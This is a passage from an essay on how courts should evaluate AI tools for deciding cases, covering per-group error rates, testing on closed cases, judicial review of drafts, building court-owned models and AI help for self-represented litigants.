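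Separate scores for the two groups would solve this problem, but they can hide another. Suppose only 80 of the 800 self-represented claims deserve to succeed. A program that always recommends dismissal would be right in 720 cases, or 90 percent, and would score much higher than the tool in the table, even though it would reject every valid claim.

The tool that is right 65 percent of the time might be more useful. If it recognises 60 of the 80 valid claims and wrongly favours 260 weak ones, a clerk who read those 320 complaints would find three-quarters of the people with a good case. It would be terrible at deciding cases, since most of the claims it favours are weak. Courts should therefore ask how many valid claims a tool rejects and how many weak ones it accepts, then judge whether those numbers are acceptable for the job they have in mind.

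### What a court could require

Courts should first ask the company for a list of sources. The company may not know what a rented model learned in pretraining, but it knows which opinions and filings its own search program covers, from which courts and for which years. A court could compare that list with its docket and see, for example, that the tool has the appeals court's published decisions but not the unpublished ones in which prisoners most often appear. Litigants should get the same list and be told that the court is using the tool.

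Then comes a test on the court's own past cases. The Michigan Supreme Court compared Learned Hand's output with its own earlier work before signing a contract, according to a press release from Learned Hand (2025). The company didn't give the results there, but the method is right, and a careful version would have a few more steps:

1. Choose closed cases at random within each group, such as commercial, employment and self-represented, and make sure that they are newer than the model's training data.
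2. Give the tool only the papers the judge had on the day before the ruling.
3. Run each case several times, since a model can change its answer.
4. Report valid claims rejected and weak claims accepted for each group, and repeat the test when the company changes the model.

The one-line orders that are useless as training text are valuable here. The judge wrote no reasons, so a model can't have memorised them.

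The required sample is manageable. To measure an accuracy of 65 percent to within five points, the court needs about 350 cases from each group, or 700 for two groups. If a lawyer spent two hours on each case, the work would take about 1,400 hours, most of a working year, and would probably cost less than the Los Angeles contract. With only 150 self-represented cases, the margin of error would be nearly eight points.

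Deciding what counts as the right answer is harder. If the court uses its own past rulings, the tool scores higher for repeating the judges' mistakes. A better method is to have two judges decide some of the test cases again without seeing the original ruling. This also shows how often judges disagree, and a tool can hardly be expected to match judges' answers more often than judges match each other's.

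#### Both sides' papers

The tool must read everything the judge would read. It can easily miss pages when one party files clean digital briefs and the other files photographs of handwritten pages. If the worker had written her own opposition and the software couldn't read two of its pages, a summary might report that she had no answer to the missing week. A court could require the tool to list every document it read and any pages it couldn't make out, and have a clerk deal with the gaps before anyone reads the summary.

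A model can produce a lopsided result even when it has all the papers in a case. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) had a model write questions for judges to ask at an oral argument. The model divided its questions among the issues in roughly the same proportions as the briefs did. Judges, by contrast, often ask about whatever the parties avoided. In the wage case, that would be the time clock, which the company never mentions.

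The same model also accepted a false account of an important precedent when Ho and Martin included one in a question. An opposing lawyer would normally correct such a mistake, but a litigant without a lawyer might not. So a court's test should include some cases where one party's brief misstates the law and nobody objects.

#### A human decision, with reasons

Nearly every policy leaves the decision to a person, which protects litigants only if that person catches the tool's errors. In the invented docket, the tool is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases. A judge who spots half of those mistakes, and never wrongly overrules a good recommendation, still gets 150 wrong. If the same judge working alone would get 100 wrong, the tool has made the court less accurate, and the judge would have to catch two-thirds of its errors to do as well as without it.

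Judges may not catch many of the tool's errors. One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that colleagues might get stuck on the tool's first analysis. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that some judges who took up AI early avoid this by drafting with it only after they have decided the case on their own. A court could make that a rule by having judges record a provisional result in a line or two before opening the tool's draft. The court could later count how often the draft changed the result, and for whom.

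Courts that test AI on closed cases could also directly measure how well reviewers catch errors by slipping wrong drafts in among the right ones and counting how many they find. Because the cases are closed, this would put no litigant at risk.

Written reasons are the other half of the requirement, because a party can't appeal effectively against an unexplained result. But federal trial judges fully explain only a small share of their orders, and an AI tool can write a plausible explanation for either outcome. The worker needs a sentence or two from the judge on the point that decided her case, such as why "regularly" was not enough. That would take the judge a few minutes, and faking attention to one point is harder than approving five polished pages written by AI.

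### Should courts build their own?

Federal courts hold the complaints, briefs, replies and rulings of every case they have handled, with the docket entries that connect them. No developer in this field has such a collection. An outsider would pay $1.18 million for the records of 100,000 wage cases, which the courts could copy for the cost of storage. The courts also hold sealed files that no outsider can buy.

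Other countries have used this advantage. Ferrari and colleagues report that Brazilian courts are building their own generative systems and that China has a national model for its judiciary. According to Ho and Martin, South Korea's Supreme Court is developing a sentencing model from internal court data at a cost of more than $7 million.

Seven million dollars is about 5 percent of a year's PACER fees. But the federal courts probably couldn't spend those fees on a model for judges, since it wouldn't give the public access to court records. Congress would have to provide the money.

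Ho and Martin doubt that American courts could run a model on their own computers, because the courts are short of technical staff and have trouble with ordinary document management. A court that did so would also have to use a smaller, openly available model, which may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

Training a model on a court's records would fix the shortage of filings from people without lawyers, but the model would reproduce the court's habits, including any bias in its past rulings. A model trained on sealed files might also reveal their contents.

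Ho and Martin propose a cheaper arrangement, in which the judiciary would run a secure site where judges could try leading commercial models side by side. Stanford has a site like this for nearly 40,000 people, with one or two full-time engineers and model fees in the tens of thousands of dollars a month. The contracts would forbid the AI companies from keeping what judges type or training on it. This matters because AI companies are often in court, and a company shouldn't be able to read the questions asked by the judge hearing its case.

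They also think judges should compare the legal publishers' tools with general models. When they asked for every federal crime in the United States Code, Westlaw's survey tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and made up 121. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have declined to take part in some public comparisons, but a court that pays for their products can insist on a comparison.

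A ban on training protects litigants' papers, but it also stops commercial models from learning from the cases that the affordable record lacks. If judges want a tool that handles prisoners' complaints well, someone has to let a developer train it on such complaints.

The most promising compromise may be to train only a search program on the full record. Legal training helped the small search programs that Hou and colleagues tested, and a small program is cheap to run on a court's own machines. The judge would then read the actual rulings, including those that never reached Westlaw, and any leading model could summarise them. Errors in search results are also much easier to spot than a flaw that a model learned in training.

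Courts should test AI tools before deciding whether to buy, build or ban them. The test would need the same few hundred closed cases for any of these decisions, and several courts could share the work. If they kept the cases secret from developers, the set would stay useful for years. Outsiders would need some way to check the courts' claims. The easiest would be for the courts to publish the scores for each group and let an independent university team rerun the test.

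### The case for using AI anyway

The comparison so far has been with a careful judge who has time to read everything, but many litigants don't get one. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* reports that panelists at a Stanford conference described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings, and three-quarters of litigants appearing without a lawyer. Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, said that eight in ten state court hearings are delayed. He sells a remedy for delay, so his figure should be checked, but few people who have used a busy state court will doubt the general picture.

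Human judges are also inconsistent. In laboratory experiments, sympathy swayed them in a case where GPT-4o followed precedent. Klapper concedes that his tool may be biased but argues that its advantage over people is that it can be tested. He is right, and that is a good reason to publish the tests.

AI already helps some people who can't afford a lawyer. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford finding that more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. Many of those plaintiffs would otherwise have had no help. In The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, a legal aid attorney says that as many as half of low-income tenants facing eviction in New York come to court without a lawyer, although the law promises them one.

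Courts can use AI to help people without lawyers, the group that the affordable record neglects, while keeping it out of the decision. These litigants filed nearly half of the appeals in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, last year, and many of the appeals were handwritten. Thomas says the court now uses AI to turn the handwriting into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check tens of thousands of filings for technical faults, so that clerks can ask for a corrected copy. These uses need some checking too, and the simplest check would be to send litigants the typed version and ask whether it is right.

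The harder proposals concern the rulings themselves. Self-represented plaintiffs are filing more, and The Decoder reports that their cases' docket entries in the first 180 days were 158 percent above the earlier average by mid-2025. To cope with that, Shah and Levy suggest letting federal judges draft with AI, sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or creating a new lower tier of court that would work "mostly with AI". (The national guidance already permits some drafting, though individual judges and courts forbid it.)

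Letting AI draft after the judge has decided seems reasonable for any court that has done the tests. The new tier is a much bigger step. Simple cases are mostly small ones, and they mostly involve the people for whom there is the least evidence that the tools work. In the invented docket, commercial litigants would keep their judges while everyone else would get the tool that is wrong 35 percent of the time.

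An AI tool could still be worth trying if each litigant agrees to it and anyone who loses can have a judge hear the case afresh. The warehouse worker might well accept a fast, imperfect answer about a few hundred dollars in overtime if the alternative were a two-year wait. But to choose sensibly, she would need to know how often the tool is wrong in cases brought by people like her, and at present no court could tell her.
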